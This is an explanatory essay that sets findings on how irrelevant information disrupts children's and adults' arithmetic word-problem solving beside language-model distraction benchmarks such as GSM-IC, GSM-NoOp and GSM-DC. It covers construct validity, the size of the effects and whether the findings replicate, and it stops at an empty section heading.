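# What Studies of Human Distraction Teach About Testing the Robustness of Language Models

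## What is a distractor, and what is a distraction test meant to measure?

A distraction test compares how well the same solver does on a problem with and without added information that isn't needed to solve it. Psychologists have run such tests on children and adults since at least the 1970s, usually with school arithmetic. Since 2023, AI researchers have built similar tests for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of a set of arithmetic problems, citing the psychological studies as part of their motivation. To work out what the resulting fall in accuracy measures, it helps to look first at how people solve problems that contain no irrelevant information.

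### Word problems and the steps in solving them

Most of this research uses word problems. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gives the standard definition: a word problem describes a situation in words and asks one or more questions that the solver can answer by applying school mathematics to the numbers in the text. Verschaffel, Depaepe and Van Dooren (2020), in *Word Problems in Mathematics Education*, distinguish these from bare sums (4 + 5 = ?) and from the quantitative questions of ordinary life, such as whether there is enough petrol to drive home. A driver has to work out which quantities matter and find them, while a pupil is usually given only the quantities needed. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015), in *Word problems*, a review of what makes word problems hard, note that textbooks implicitly teach children that every problem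 has a solution and every number in it is needed.

An ordinary math word problem might read, "Mira buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many does she have left?" The answer is 19.

Stephany (2021), in *The influence of reading comprehension on solving mathematical word problems*, describes the steps in solving such a problem. The solver reads the text and forms a situation model, a mental picture of what the story describes. Here, a girl has three full boxes of pencils and gives a handful to her brother. The solver then drops whatever the calculation does not need, such as the fact that the boy is a brother and not a cousin, and chooses the mathematics, 3 × 8 − 5. The solver calculates 24 and then 19, and finally checks the answer against the story. Nortvedt (2010), in *Understanding and solving multistep arithmetic word problems*, stresses that checking means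 more than redoing the sums. The solver should also ask whether 19 is a sensible number of pencils for someone who started with 24 and gave a few away, and students often fail to catch nonsensical answers.

Many solvers pick out the numbers and a keyword or two and turn them straight into operations, a shortcut that psychologists call direct translation. "Boxes of" suggests multiplying, "gives" suggests subtracting, and the solver gets 19 while hardly picturing Mira's situation. A teacher therefore cannot tell from a correct answer to the original problem whether the child understood the story. This is a large part of the case for adding irrelevant information. Hickendorff put unneeded numbers into some problems to make it harder for pupils to skip the modelling step.

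Psychologists disagree about whether the steps come one after another. On older, sequential accounts, people understand the text first and then turn to the numbers, which would give them a chance to discard an irrelevant number before it interfered. On interactive accounts, they process the numbers as they read. Roth, Nuerk and colleagues (2025), in *Can't help processing numbers with text*, tested this by tracking people's eye movements on problems that had no solution, so the numbers were of no use, and varying how hard those numbers were to calculate with. They report evidence that people process text and numbers at the same time. If so, people start processing an unneeded number before they can rule it out.

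### Five sentences about pencils

The pencil problem as it stands is a base problem, meaning it contains only what the solver needs. A distractor is a statement that a tester adds to a base problem without changing the correct answer. (In multiple-choice testing, "distractor" means a wrong option.) A variant is a base problem with one particular distractor added. Here are five sentences that a tester might add just before the question.

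| Added sentence | Correct answer | Answer if the solver uses the new number |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It is raining. | 19 | no number to use |
| (b) The shop is 12 km away. | 19 | 31 or 7 |
| (c) Her friend Leo has 7 pencils. | 19 | 26 or 12 |
| (d) Four of her pencils are shorter than the rest. | 19 | 15 |
| (e) Four of her pencils are broken. | 19, or arguably 15 | 15 |

The rain, the shop, Leo and the short pencils are all distractors, but they differ in distractor similarity, which is how far a distractor shares topic, people, objects, units or number size with the information the solver needs. The rain shares none of these. The distance to the shop adds a number, but in kilometres rather than pencils. Leo's 7 are also pencils and differ only in their owner. The 4 short pencils belong to Mira and are among those the question asks about, so nothing in the wording shows that the 4 is irrelevant,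 and the solver has to recognise that length doesn't affect the count. A distractor of this last kind is a null-effect statement.

AI researchers have drawn similar distinctions. Shi and colleagues varied whether the added sentence kept to the topic of the story, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the story, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They counted a number as similar if it was between a tenth and ten times some number in the problem or its solution, so 12 km would count but 1,000 km would not. *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on problems with added distractors, has separate categories for quantities that belong to a related person or thing (Leo's pencils would be an example) and for null-effect statements.

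Under this definition, a distractor only has to leave the answer unchanged, so it can still be odd. In one example from Shi and colleagues, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The distractor adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica was 4 then, so he was 12, which makes him 14 when Claire was born. The answer is still 24, but a solver who checks whether the story makes sense has more reason to stumble over the added sentence than one who doesn't.

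The unneeded material can also be a single number added to an existing sentence, which barely lengthens the text. In one version of one of Hickendorff's problems, 684 cyclists "from different countries" start a race and 248 drop out. In the other version, the cyclists come from 10 different countries.

The sentence about broken pencils is ambiguous. If a broken pencil is still a pencil, Mira has 19 left. If the question is how many she can write with, the answer is 15, assuming her brother took none of the broken ones, which is also unclear. Although this sentence opens with the same five words as the one about short pencils, 15 is a defensible answer here and plainly a mistake there. Some published benchmarks contain similarly ambiguous additions, which affects how much we can trust their scores.

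### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose the tester adds the sentence about short pencils and a solver answers 15. The most obvious explanation is that the solver did not notice that the sentence was irrelevant. Most people would call this being distracted, and in terms of the steps above, it is a fault in building or simplifying the situation model.

A child in a hurry may also know that length does not matter and still subtract the 4 out of a habit of using every number. Psychologists would attribute that to a failure of inhibition, the ability to suppress irrelevant information or a habitual response. Hickendorff lists the effort of inhibition, the extra work of modelling a more complicated situation, and plain misuse of the number as separate reasons to expect harm. However, the 444 Dutch pupils in that study showed no reliable loss.

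Some solvers use the number on purpose. A pupil who has learned that textbooks never include a number that isn't needed has reason to think the 4 must be used. Daroczy and colleagues recount the best-known demonstration, in which researchers told 97 first and second graders that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the children calculated an age from those numbers. Many of them may have understood the text and followed the rules of school arithmetic as they knew them.

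A solver who never considers the short pencils can also arrive at 15 through ordinary miscalculation, by thinking that 3 × 8 is 20. Errors like this are common. Nortvedt had 19 Norwegian eighth graders think aloud while solving a shopping problem that contained no irrelevant information, and for the students with below-average numeracy the main obstacle was carrying out the basic operations. Nortvedt also describes students who calculated correctly from a wrong situation model, and so solved a different problem from the one on the page.

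Finally, a distractor makes the text longer, which gives any reader more chances to lose track of it. A solver might forget the brother and answer 24 after reading about the rain or the shop, in which case the distractor's content would not be the cause. Testers can check for this with neutral filler, which is added text of the same length as the distractor but with no number and no link to the question. For example, "It is raining hard this afternoon" has as many words as the sentence about Leo.

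The wrong answer helps somewhat to tell these causes apart. If someone answers 26 to the Leo version, they almost certainly included Leo's 7 in the sum. But they could have failed to notice, noticed and used the number anyway, or used it deliberately. Most benchmarks record only whether the answer was right.

### Constructs and the two threats to validity

Which of these causes a distraction test should pick up depends on the construct, the ability or trait that the tester wants to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which brought the idea into general use, describes a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A person's resistance to distraction is postulated because nobody can observe it directly, as one can observe whether they typed 19. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports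 reading a score as a measure of the construct.

Validity therefore belongs to the meaning people give the scores, not to the test itself, as Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Suppose a solver gets 90% of base problems right and 75% of the Leo variants. The 15-point difference is the distraction cost, which is the loss in accuracy from a control problem to its variant (or, in other studies, the extra time or text used). This difference might be good evidence that the solver confuses one person's pencils with another's, but very poor evidence that the solver cannot reason.

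AI researchers now use the same vocabulary. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, the collection of school word problems from which Shi and colleagues took their base problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is short-answer problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence for construct validity. The phenomenon is the weak part of a distraction benchmark, because "robustness to irrelevant information" could mean judging correctly which statements matter, or keeping a statement out of the calculation after correctly judging it irrelevant. A designer who has not chosen between these meanings cannot say which wrong answers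 count as failures of robustness.

Messick names two major threats to construct validity. One is construct-irrelevant variance, differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. If the pencil test is meant to measure how well solvers judge relevance, a solver who thinks that 3 × 8 is 20 loses marks for an unrelated reason. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. If the added sentence always comes immediately before the question, as in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, a solver who learned to skip the last statement would score perfectly on Leo, the shop and the short pencils without judging relevance.

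The other threat is construct underrepresentation, where a test fails to cover important parts of the construct. A tester who wrote a hundred variants of the pencil problem, all with distances in kilometres as distractors, would have a large but narrow test. A solver who discards numbers with the wrong unit would pass it, but might still add Leo's pencils to Mira's every time.

Messick warns that people will argue about what counts as irrelevant variance, and text length is a good example. Errors caused by length alone are contamination in a study of relevance judgements, but they are part of what a test should measure if its purpose is to find out whether a solver can cope with long, cluttered documents.

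### People and models

Human studies can help designers of AI benchmarks because researchers have already faced many of the same problems. They have had to match the distracting version of a story to the plain one, decide which kinds of similarity to vary, and separate weak arithmetic from weak reading. They have also made specific predictions that a benchmark can test on models, such as which kinds of solver are most affected by distractors.

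Human studies cannot show what causes a model's errors. Explanations of human errors draw on working memory capacity (how much a person can hold and process in mind at once), inhibition, and years of lessons in which every number mattered. The evidence for models is different. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on simple arithmetic questions padded with remarks such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. When the model answered wrongly, it had given far more attention to the distracting words than when it answered correctly. "Attention" here means the weights that determine how much a network draws on earlier parts of its text, and it has little in common with human attention beyond the name. The finding is also a correlation, so the heavy attention could be either a cause or a result of the mistake. A model that has already begun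 to calculate with the cat's weight will draw on the words that mention it.

When a model's errors resemble a child's, the resemblance is little evidence of whether they have the same cause. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, a 2025 review from mathematics education, reports that o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, solved all 213 standard problems of one category correctly in each of five repetitions, but also produced solutions to 29% of the nonsensical problems. This closely resembles the children's answers to the captain problem. But a child who adds sheep to goats may be following a classroom rule that the child could state if asked, while a model may have learned a similar regularity from its training text or may be failing for a reason with no human counterpart. If Leo's 7 pencils mislead children more often than the 12 km do, that is a reason to try both sentences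 on a model, but the model's result will still need its own explanation.

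## How much does irrelevant information hurt people, and how solid is the finding?

The psychological evidence that Shi and colleagues drew on is uneven. Schoolchildren usually do worse when a problem contains irrelevant information, but how much worse is hard to measure. University students solving easy problems are affected so little that three research groups have disagreed about which distractors, if any, hurt performance.

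### Schoolchildren

Muth (1984), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 200 sixth graders problems in the style of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US national testing programme. Adding extraneous information lowered accuracy, but complicating the sentences made no significant difference. This is some evidence that extra material does more than make a text harder to read. It isn't conclusive, because extraneous information always gives the child more to read, while a complicated sentence isn't necessarily longer.

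Muth also measured the children's reading and calculation abilities, which together accounted for 54% of the variance in accuracy. Reading alone accounted for 14 percentage points, calculation alone for 8, and the overlap between the two for the other 32. So a test that adds distractors to word problems is partly a test of reading.

Eight years later, Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, found the same effect in 140 eighth graders. An extra calculation step also lowered accuracy, and some students revealed several misconceptions when they thought aloud. The explanation is less settled than the effect. In 1984 Muth suggested that extraneous information overloads children's limited capacity to process a problem. Daroczy and colleagues attribute the harm to solvers' belief that they should use every number in the text. Both explanations predict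 wrong answers, so a drop in accuracy can't show which is right.

The abstracts of Muth's two papers report the direction of the effect but not its size, so a benchmark designer who relies on them can't tell whether to expect a loss of two points or twenty. A more recent study, Mostafavi (2024), reports that sixth graders solved comparison problems better without irrelevant numbers. But it was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, and it tested only 70 pupils from one school in Arak, Iran, on 12 problems.

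Hickendorff's study of Dutch pupils, which found no reliable loss, looks at first like a contradiction. Each pupil worked on 16 word problems that contained one unneeded number and 16 that did not, split between two sessions about a week apart. These are the percentages that they got right:

| Grade | One-step, plain | One-step, extra number | Two-step, plain | Two-step, extra number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
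| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

In every grade, and for both kinds of problem, pupils did worse with the extra number. The overall loss was 3.8 points on one-step problems and 3.4 on two-step problems, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.42).

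The gap was probably not significant because the statistical model allowed every problem to have its own difficulty. This is sensible, but with only 16 problems of each kind, a few that happened to be hard could produce a gap of three or four points. In another of Hickendorff's analyses, the same kind of model found no significant difference between one-step and two-step problems (p = 0.08), even though pupils scored 13 points lower on the two-step ones, so it could easily fail to detect a four-point difference. The result is therefore compatible with a modest loss and is not evidence that Dutch children ignore extra numbers. The third graders' two-step scores don't help settle the question, because they got only 9% right and their scores could not fall much further.

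The loss may still be smaller in the Netherlands than elsewhere. Hickendorff points out that Dutch mathematics lessons use realistic situations throughout, so pupils there have probably met a wider variety of problems. Hickendorff suggests testing these pupils on problems with more than one piece of irrelevant information.

### Slower answers and eye movements

Irrelevant information can also slow people down. *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds*, a 2026 study, compared arithmetic problems in plain text with problems that came with an irrelevant picture. The children were equally accurate on both but slower when there was a picture, perhaps because they noticed it and then ignored it. An earlier study of useless pictures found the same pattern. The result suggests that equal accuracy doesn't always mean equal effort, although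 a picture is not the same as a distractor sentence.

Researchers can track solvers' eyes to see what they do with the extra time. Cook and Rieser (2005) did this with children solving story problems that contained irrelevant information, to learn how children find the facts that matter. Eye tracking records the process as well as the answer, but its results are hard to interpret. *Eye-tracking methodology in mathematics education research* (Strohmaier et al., 2020) reviews 161 studies and reports conflicting interpretations of gaze. Some researchers argue that strong students look at important material for less time because they take it in faster. Others have found that experts spend relatively more time on relevant material because they are better at identifying it. In the pencil problem, a child who keeps looking at Leo's 7 pencils may be about to add them, or may be checking that they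 don't count.

The eye-tracking experiments in the review were also small, with 29 participants on average. Samples of that size can suggest how solvers handle a distractor, but they are too small to measure a loss of a few percentage points. Only 28% of the studies included primary or secondary pupils.

### Older adults

In one of the oldest studies in this literature, Hoyer and colleagues (1979) varied the amount of irrelevant information in problems they gave to adults of different ages. Patrick Rabbitt had concluded from an experiment in 1965 that older people are less able to ignore irrelevant items.

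Maylor and Watson (2005) explain why this conclusion doesn't easily follow. Older people suffer more from added difficulty in a very wide range of tasks, so a general change, such as slowing, might explain the pattern just as well as a specific failure to ignore things would. Suppose a young adult takes 1.0 second on a plain task and 1.2 seconds with irrelevant items, while an older adult takes 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. The irrelevant items slow the older adult by 0.3 seconds and the young adult by 0.2, but both take 20% longer.

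When people know in advance where the target will appear, items elsewhere distract older adults no more than young ones under some conditions. Madden suggests that older adults' difficulty may lie in attending to relevant information rather than in ignoring the rest. An age difference in how much distractors hurt performance is therefore weak evidence of a difference in the ability to ignore them, and the same goes for a difference between a weak language model and a strong one.

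### The architect's sketches

The studies discussed so far tested whether irrelevant information does harm. In 2010 Andrew Mattarella-Micke and Sian Beilock, then at the University of Chicago, argued more specifically that an irrelevant number does harm when it is a tempting wrong answer and the story keeps it in the reader's mind. Other researchers have since tested this claim with larger samples.

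Most adults recall that 7 × 9 is 63 without working it out. According to a model by the psychologist Robert Siegler, wrong answers also come to mind and compete with the right one. The sum of the two numbers is a strong competitor. For example, people are slower and less accurate at rejecting 4 × 5 = 9 than 4 × 5 = 8.

The rest of the argument comes from research on reading, which found that readers recognise an object more quickly if the main character still has it (he put on a sweatshirt) than if he has parted with it (he took the sweatshirt off). Psychologists call this foregrounding. The foregrounding hypothesis is the claim that a foregrounded number can disrupt arithmetic.

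In one of the problems, an architect called Alexis picks up 16 sketches and takes the elevator to a meeting. She travels 7 floors, each 9 feet tall, and the solver must work out how many feet she travelled. The answer is 63 and the sketches are irrelevant, but 16 is the sum of 7 and 9, and Alexis is still holding the sketches when the solver starts to calculate. Under the foregrounding hypothesis, the 16 should interfere with recalling 63. The interference should be weaker if she sets the sketches aside before leaving, or if their number isn't the sum, such as 15.

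The researchers analysed the results of 36 of the 38 participants in the first experiment. As predicted, participants made more multiplication errors when the number was the sum and the character kept the objects. Their error rate was about 5 percentage points higher than with a control number. When the character parted with the objects, the choice of number made no significant difference.

The 5-point rise in errors rests on very few answers. Each of the 36 participants solved 36 multiplication problems, nine in each of the four conditions, so the rise amounts to about 16 extra mistakes in total. Participants also answered faster in the condition where they made the most errors (5.1 seconds against 5.7), which suggests they may have been hurrying, although the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for speed.

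The second experiment had 21 participants and found the same pattern. It also measured their working memory capacity by having them remember letters while judging whether sentences made sense. Among the 18 with usable data, people with lower scores lost more accuracy to the foregrounded sum (a correlation of −0.65), but the correlation was close to zero when the character parted with the objects. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock concluded that a careless story can turn a mathematics test into a partial test of working memory, which would be construct-irrelevant variance. But 18 people are very few for comparing correlations, and the difference between these two was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

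If 16 competes with 63, some people should answer 16, but hardly anyone made this kind of mistake. Sums accounted for 5.6% of the wrong answers in the first experiment and 4.1% in the second. The researchers suggested that the extra number was strong enough to disrupt recall but too weak to replace the right answer. That is possible, but the hypothesis still lacks its most distinctive evidence.

Support is also mixed for one premise of the foregrounding hypothesis, that the surrounding story affects how strongly people activate arithmetic facts. In an earlier experiment, people who had just seen two digits were slow to confirm that the sum of the digits wasn't one of them, but only if the digits came with things that belong together, such as tulips and daisies. Brown, Mazzocco and colleagues (2016), in *Uncanny Sums and Products May Prompt "Wise Choices"*, repeated the test with 92 adults.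 They found the delay both for things that belong together and for mismatched objects such as eels and webs. When they paired an object with something intangible, as in goats and tactics, the effect reversed. Context seems to matter, but not in the orderly way the hypothesis requires.

### A different pattern

*Inconsistent operations* (Jarosz and Jaeger, 2018) proposed that the verbs hurt performance. "Picked up" suggests adding and "put down" suggests subtracting. Addition interferes with multiplication, and subtraction can interfere with division because some people divide by subtracting repeatedly. On this inconsistent-operations hypothesis, picking up the sketches should make it harder to calculate 7 × 9, as Mattarella-Micke and Beilock had also predicted. Setting them aside should make it harder to work out how many 9-foot floors there are in 63 feet, which the foregrounding hypothesis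 doesn't predict. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock had included division problems in their 2010 experiments only as filler and had not analysed them.

In three experiments, with 66, 94 and 100 participants, Jarosz and Jaeger found more errors on division problems when the character parted with the objects. The difference remained when they removed the irrelevant numbers and kept the words. They found no difference for multiplication, so they confirmed only half of their hypothesis and did not reproduce the 2010 result.

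Their findings on working memory were inconsistent too. In the first experiment, people with high capacity made fewer errors overall but were no less sensitive to the wording. In the second, the researchers warned participants that they might have to remember any number in the story, and people with low capacity made more errors on division problems in which the character parted with the objects. In the third, working memory had no significant effect.

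### A replication that found neither effect

Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues (2021) tested both hypotheses on Canadian undergraduates, 205 in one study and 359 in another. In one of their stories, Jane, a wristwatch model, puts nail polish on 5 fingers and then works at 2 photoshoots of 3 hours each. The question is how many hours she worked. In other versions, she takes the polish off, or the number of fingers is 4, which, unlike 5, is not the sum of 2 and 3. In the second study, the researchers compared the 5 with the word "some", so the control version had no irrelevant number.

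They reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no effect means that the data are 12 times as likely if there is no effect as they are if there is one. All the Bayes factors for the two hypotheses favoured no effect:

| Possible effect | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or parting with the objects (multiplication) | 12.2 | 11.8 |
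| The sum instead of another number (Study 1) or "some" (Study 2) | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Both together, as the foregrounding hypothesis predicts | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Wording that hurts one operation more than the other, as the inconsistent-operations hypothesis predicts | 7.7 | 11.1 |

One conventional test did find a difference. In the second study, participants got 5.4% of multiplication problems wrong when there was an irrelevant number and 4.6% when there wasn't (p = 0.04). The Bayes factor still favoured no effect by nearly 8 to 1. The two can disagree because a Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects, many of them much larger than 0.8 percentage points. Even if the difference is real, it is tiny. Each person solved 16 multiplication problems with an irrelevant number, so it amounts to about one extra mistake for every eight people.

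Across both studies, the researchers could classify 1,463 errors. Only 18 came from adding and 10 from subtracting, and these were spread fairly evenly over the conditions. The inconsistent-operations hypothesis predicts that people will subtract in division problems where the character parts with the objects, but nobody did. Most mistakes had nothing to do with the irrelevant sentence. In 706 cases people multiplied when they should have divided, probably because the test had twice as many multiplication problems as division problems. Most of the rest were calculation errors, such as answering 48 to 9 × 6.

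### Why the results differ

Sample size is the most obvious explanation. An effect that amounts to about 16 mistakes can easily arise by chance, and the replication had roughly five to seventeen times as many participants as the original experiments.

Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also rotated their stories so that each one appeared in every condition. They suspected that the 2010 experiments had tied particular stories to particular conditions, so that the effect of a hard story could be mistaken for the effect of the wording. This criticism may be unfair, because Mattarella-Micke and Beilock describe writing four versions of each problem, one per condition, and giving each participant a version at random. Chance could still have produced some imbalance in such small groups.

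The replication also showed the whole problem at once, as a textbook would. In the original experiments, people read about the sketches on one screen and saw the arithmetic problem on the next, so they had to treat every number as potentially useful until the question arrived. Jarosz and Jaeger split their problems in two, like the original experiments, and didn't find the multiplication effect either. This makes it harder to argue that the foregrounding hypothesis applies only when people have to hold the number in memory.

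After each problem, the replicators asked a question about the story, such as what kind of model Jane was, and participants answered about 89% of these questions correctly. It is therefore unlikely that the irrelevant sentences were harmless only because participants hadn't read them.

Two weaknesses remain. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues could not obtain the original problems, so they wrote their own from the published description and tested the same hypothesis with different materials. They also excluded everyone who got fewer than half of the problems right, 40 people in the first study and 64 in the second. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but they may also have removed people who tried and were weak at solving the problems. Other research suggests that weak solvers are among the most easily distracted.

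### How large is the loss?

Skilled adults solving one-step problems lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy when the irrelevant number is in the opening of the story. The evidence doesn't establish that numbers equal to the sum, or verbs that suggest the wrong operation, are especially harmful, or that low working memory makes either of them worse. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock found a strong correlation with working memory, but among only 18 people. Jarosz and Jaeger found an effect of working memory only in the experiment where they had warned participants about a memory test, not in their other two. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues did not measure working memory.

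The finding that irrelevant information can lower schoolchildren's accuracy is fairly secure, because Muth saw the effect in two age groups and Hickendorff's figures suggest the same. The size of the effect is much less certain. Hickendorff's 3 to 4 points are the best estimate here for a single extra number in an existing sentence, but they have a wide margin of error and come from pupils with unusually varied lessons. Children who believe they must use every number could lose far more.

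These figures are a poor yardstick for language models. A model that loses ten points where people lose about one isn't necessarily much more distractible than a person, because the undergraduates had to ignore sketches while multiplying floors by feet, and nail polish while counting hours. Those distractors are more like the 12 km to the shop in the pencil problem than Leo's 7 pencils. Adults may well lose more when the extra number counts the same kind of thing the question asks about, but these experiments don't show how much more.

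## What have distraction benchmarks found in language models, and where do models stand now?

In the first tests on language models, adding one irrelevant sentence often lowered accuracy by 20 points or more, whereas an extra number lowered Dutch schoolchildren's accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. Models released since then are much better at ignoring unrelated sentences in short problems. They still lose accuracy when the information they need is scattered among similar material, and when the distractor is in a picture.

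### One sentence added to 100 easy problems

Shi and colleagues called their 2023 benchmark GSM-IC, for grade-school math with irrelevant context. They chose 100 problems from the GSM8K training set that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these need only two steps. They then wrote templates for irrelevant sentences, such as one giving somebody's shoe size, with blanks for a person and a number. Filling the blanks in different ways produced 58,052 variants of the problems, and they tested models on a random 4,000.

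The main model was code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, the standard method of giving a model a solved example to imitate and having it write out its reasoning, it solved 95.0% of the base problems but only 72.4% of the variants. It solved every tested variant for only 6 of the 100 base problems. That figure is low partly because a model has to get about 40 variants right to earn credit for one problem. A model that solved 97% of variants, with random errors, would earn credit for only about 30 of the 100.

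Some errors didn't involve the added number. In one problem, Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months. The question is how much she will spend on soap in a year, and the answer is $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model answered $96, as if Maria needed a new bar every month. With another prompting method, it used the 10 from the added sentence and answered $960.

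Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. Accuracy on the variants rose from 72.4% to 77.8% with an instruction that the model could ignore irrelevant information, to 76.8% with a distractor in the solved example, and to 88.1% with the most common of 20 sampled answers. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the variants, so the model could nearly always reach the right answer, though not reliably.

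Shi and colleagues' choice of problems probably inflated the loss. The same prompt solved only 60.3% of a larger set of GSM8K problems, so the 100 they chose suited the model. A model gets some such problems right by luck, and any change to the wording, even a harmless one, gives it a chance to get them wrong. Shi and colleagues did not test neutral filler, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy the model would have lost with harmless additions.

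### The smaller kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Apple, tested null-effect statements like the one about Mira's short pencils, which are harder to dismiss than a stranger's shoe size. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then added the null-effect statements to the templates to create GSM-NoOp.

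In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are slightly smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

All the models they tested lost accuracy on GSM-NoOp. These are some of the losses, in percentage points, compared with the original GSM8K problems:

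| Model | New names and numbers only | New names and numbers plus a null-effect statement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 32.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.6 | 29.1 |
| o1-preview | 2.2 | 17.5 |

GSM-NoOp problems change the names and numbers in the originals and also add a statement, but for these models the new names and numbers account for very little of the loss. Even the small losses in the middle column are uncertain for many models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran that comparison on 20 open models and found a significant change in only 8, though it did not re-test the added statements.

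Measuring losses in points can make a weak model look more robust than it is. Mistral-7B-v0.1 lost 28.3 points, fewer than GPT-4o, but it started at only 44.5% and ended at 16.2%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models convert statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models tended to read "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. Psychologists would call this direct translation. The researchers also hypothesised, more broadly, that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps they have seen in training.

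The kiwi errors support the first conclusion much better than the second. Children who subtract the small kiwis can still reason, and so can language models that make the same mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that mathematicians had made with AI by November 2026. Models capable of such work may still have bad habits on school problems.

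Models may have a habit of using every number in a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them, which is also what textbooks teach children to expect. If this expectation fully explained the errors, examples that break it should help. The researchers therefore showed models eight solved problems in which the solution ignored a statement that had no effect on the answer. Llama3-8B's score barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. So misunderstanding what the test allowed does not fully explain the errors, at least in these two models. Some of the remaining loss may come from added statements that a careful reader could take to be relevant.

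### Distractors drawn on a graph

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp depend on people to write sentences that don't affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated such sentences automatically for the GSM-DC benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Their program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. It then picks a solution path, which is a chain of points that leads to the quantity in the question.

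The program then adds distractors as points off the path. A distractor may be calculated from quantities on the path, but nothing on the path may depend on a distractor, so the answer cannot change. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the distractor sentences in among the rest.

In one benchmark problem, a campus has 3 general supermarkets, a science park has one more market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has markets. The question is how many meat markets there are. The science park has 4 markets, so the campus has 16 meat markets. To keep the numbers small, the benchmark uses only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of seafood shops as the sum of the other three quantities, and another states that a different campus has 4 supermarkets.

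Because the program has a record of the path, it can score the working as well as the answer. A solution passes on *step accuracy* only if every equation is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. *Path accuracy* ignores the arithmetic and requires the solution to include every quantity on the path and no others.

Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On problems with a five-step path, as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, step accuracy fell from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models' final answers held up better, which the researchers attribute to the strict answer format that the models copied from solved examples.

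The strict scoring of the working may also explain part of the gap. A model that calculates the number of seafood shops fails on path accuracy even if it never uses that number and gets the right answer. Guessing also contributes to the gap, since every answer is between 0 and 4 and a blind guess is right one time in five.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training could teach a model to ignore distractors. They trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with paths of up to 15 steps. The copies differed only in how many distractors their training problems contained. The table gives their step accuracy in percent on new problems:

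| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| More | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| A mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

The model trained without distractors lost 46 points of accuracy on problems that contained them. The model trained on the most heavily distracting problems lost only 4 points, and it did as well as the first model on problems without distractors. Training on a few distractors, however, lowered accuracy on problems without distractors by about 15 points.

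This shows that a small model can learn to ignore one kind of distractor. But the same program generated the training and test problems, so the model may have learned how the program builds distractors rather than how to judge relevance in general. Earlier work suggests smaller gains. Anantheswaran and colleagues built ProbleMathic in 2024 by adding irrelevant variables to school problems, and Yang and colleagues describe the improvement from training on it as partial.

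### Short texts in 2025 and 2026

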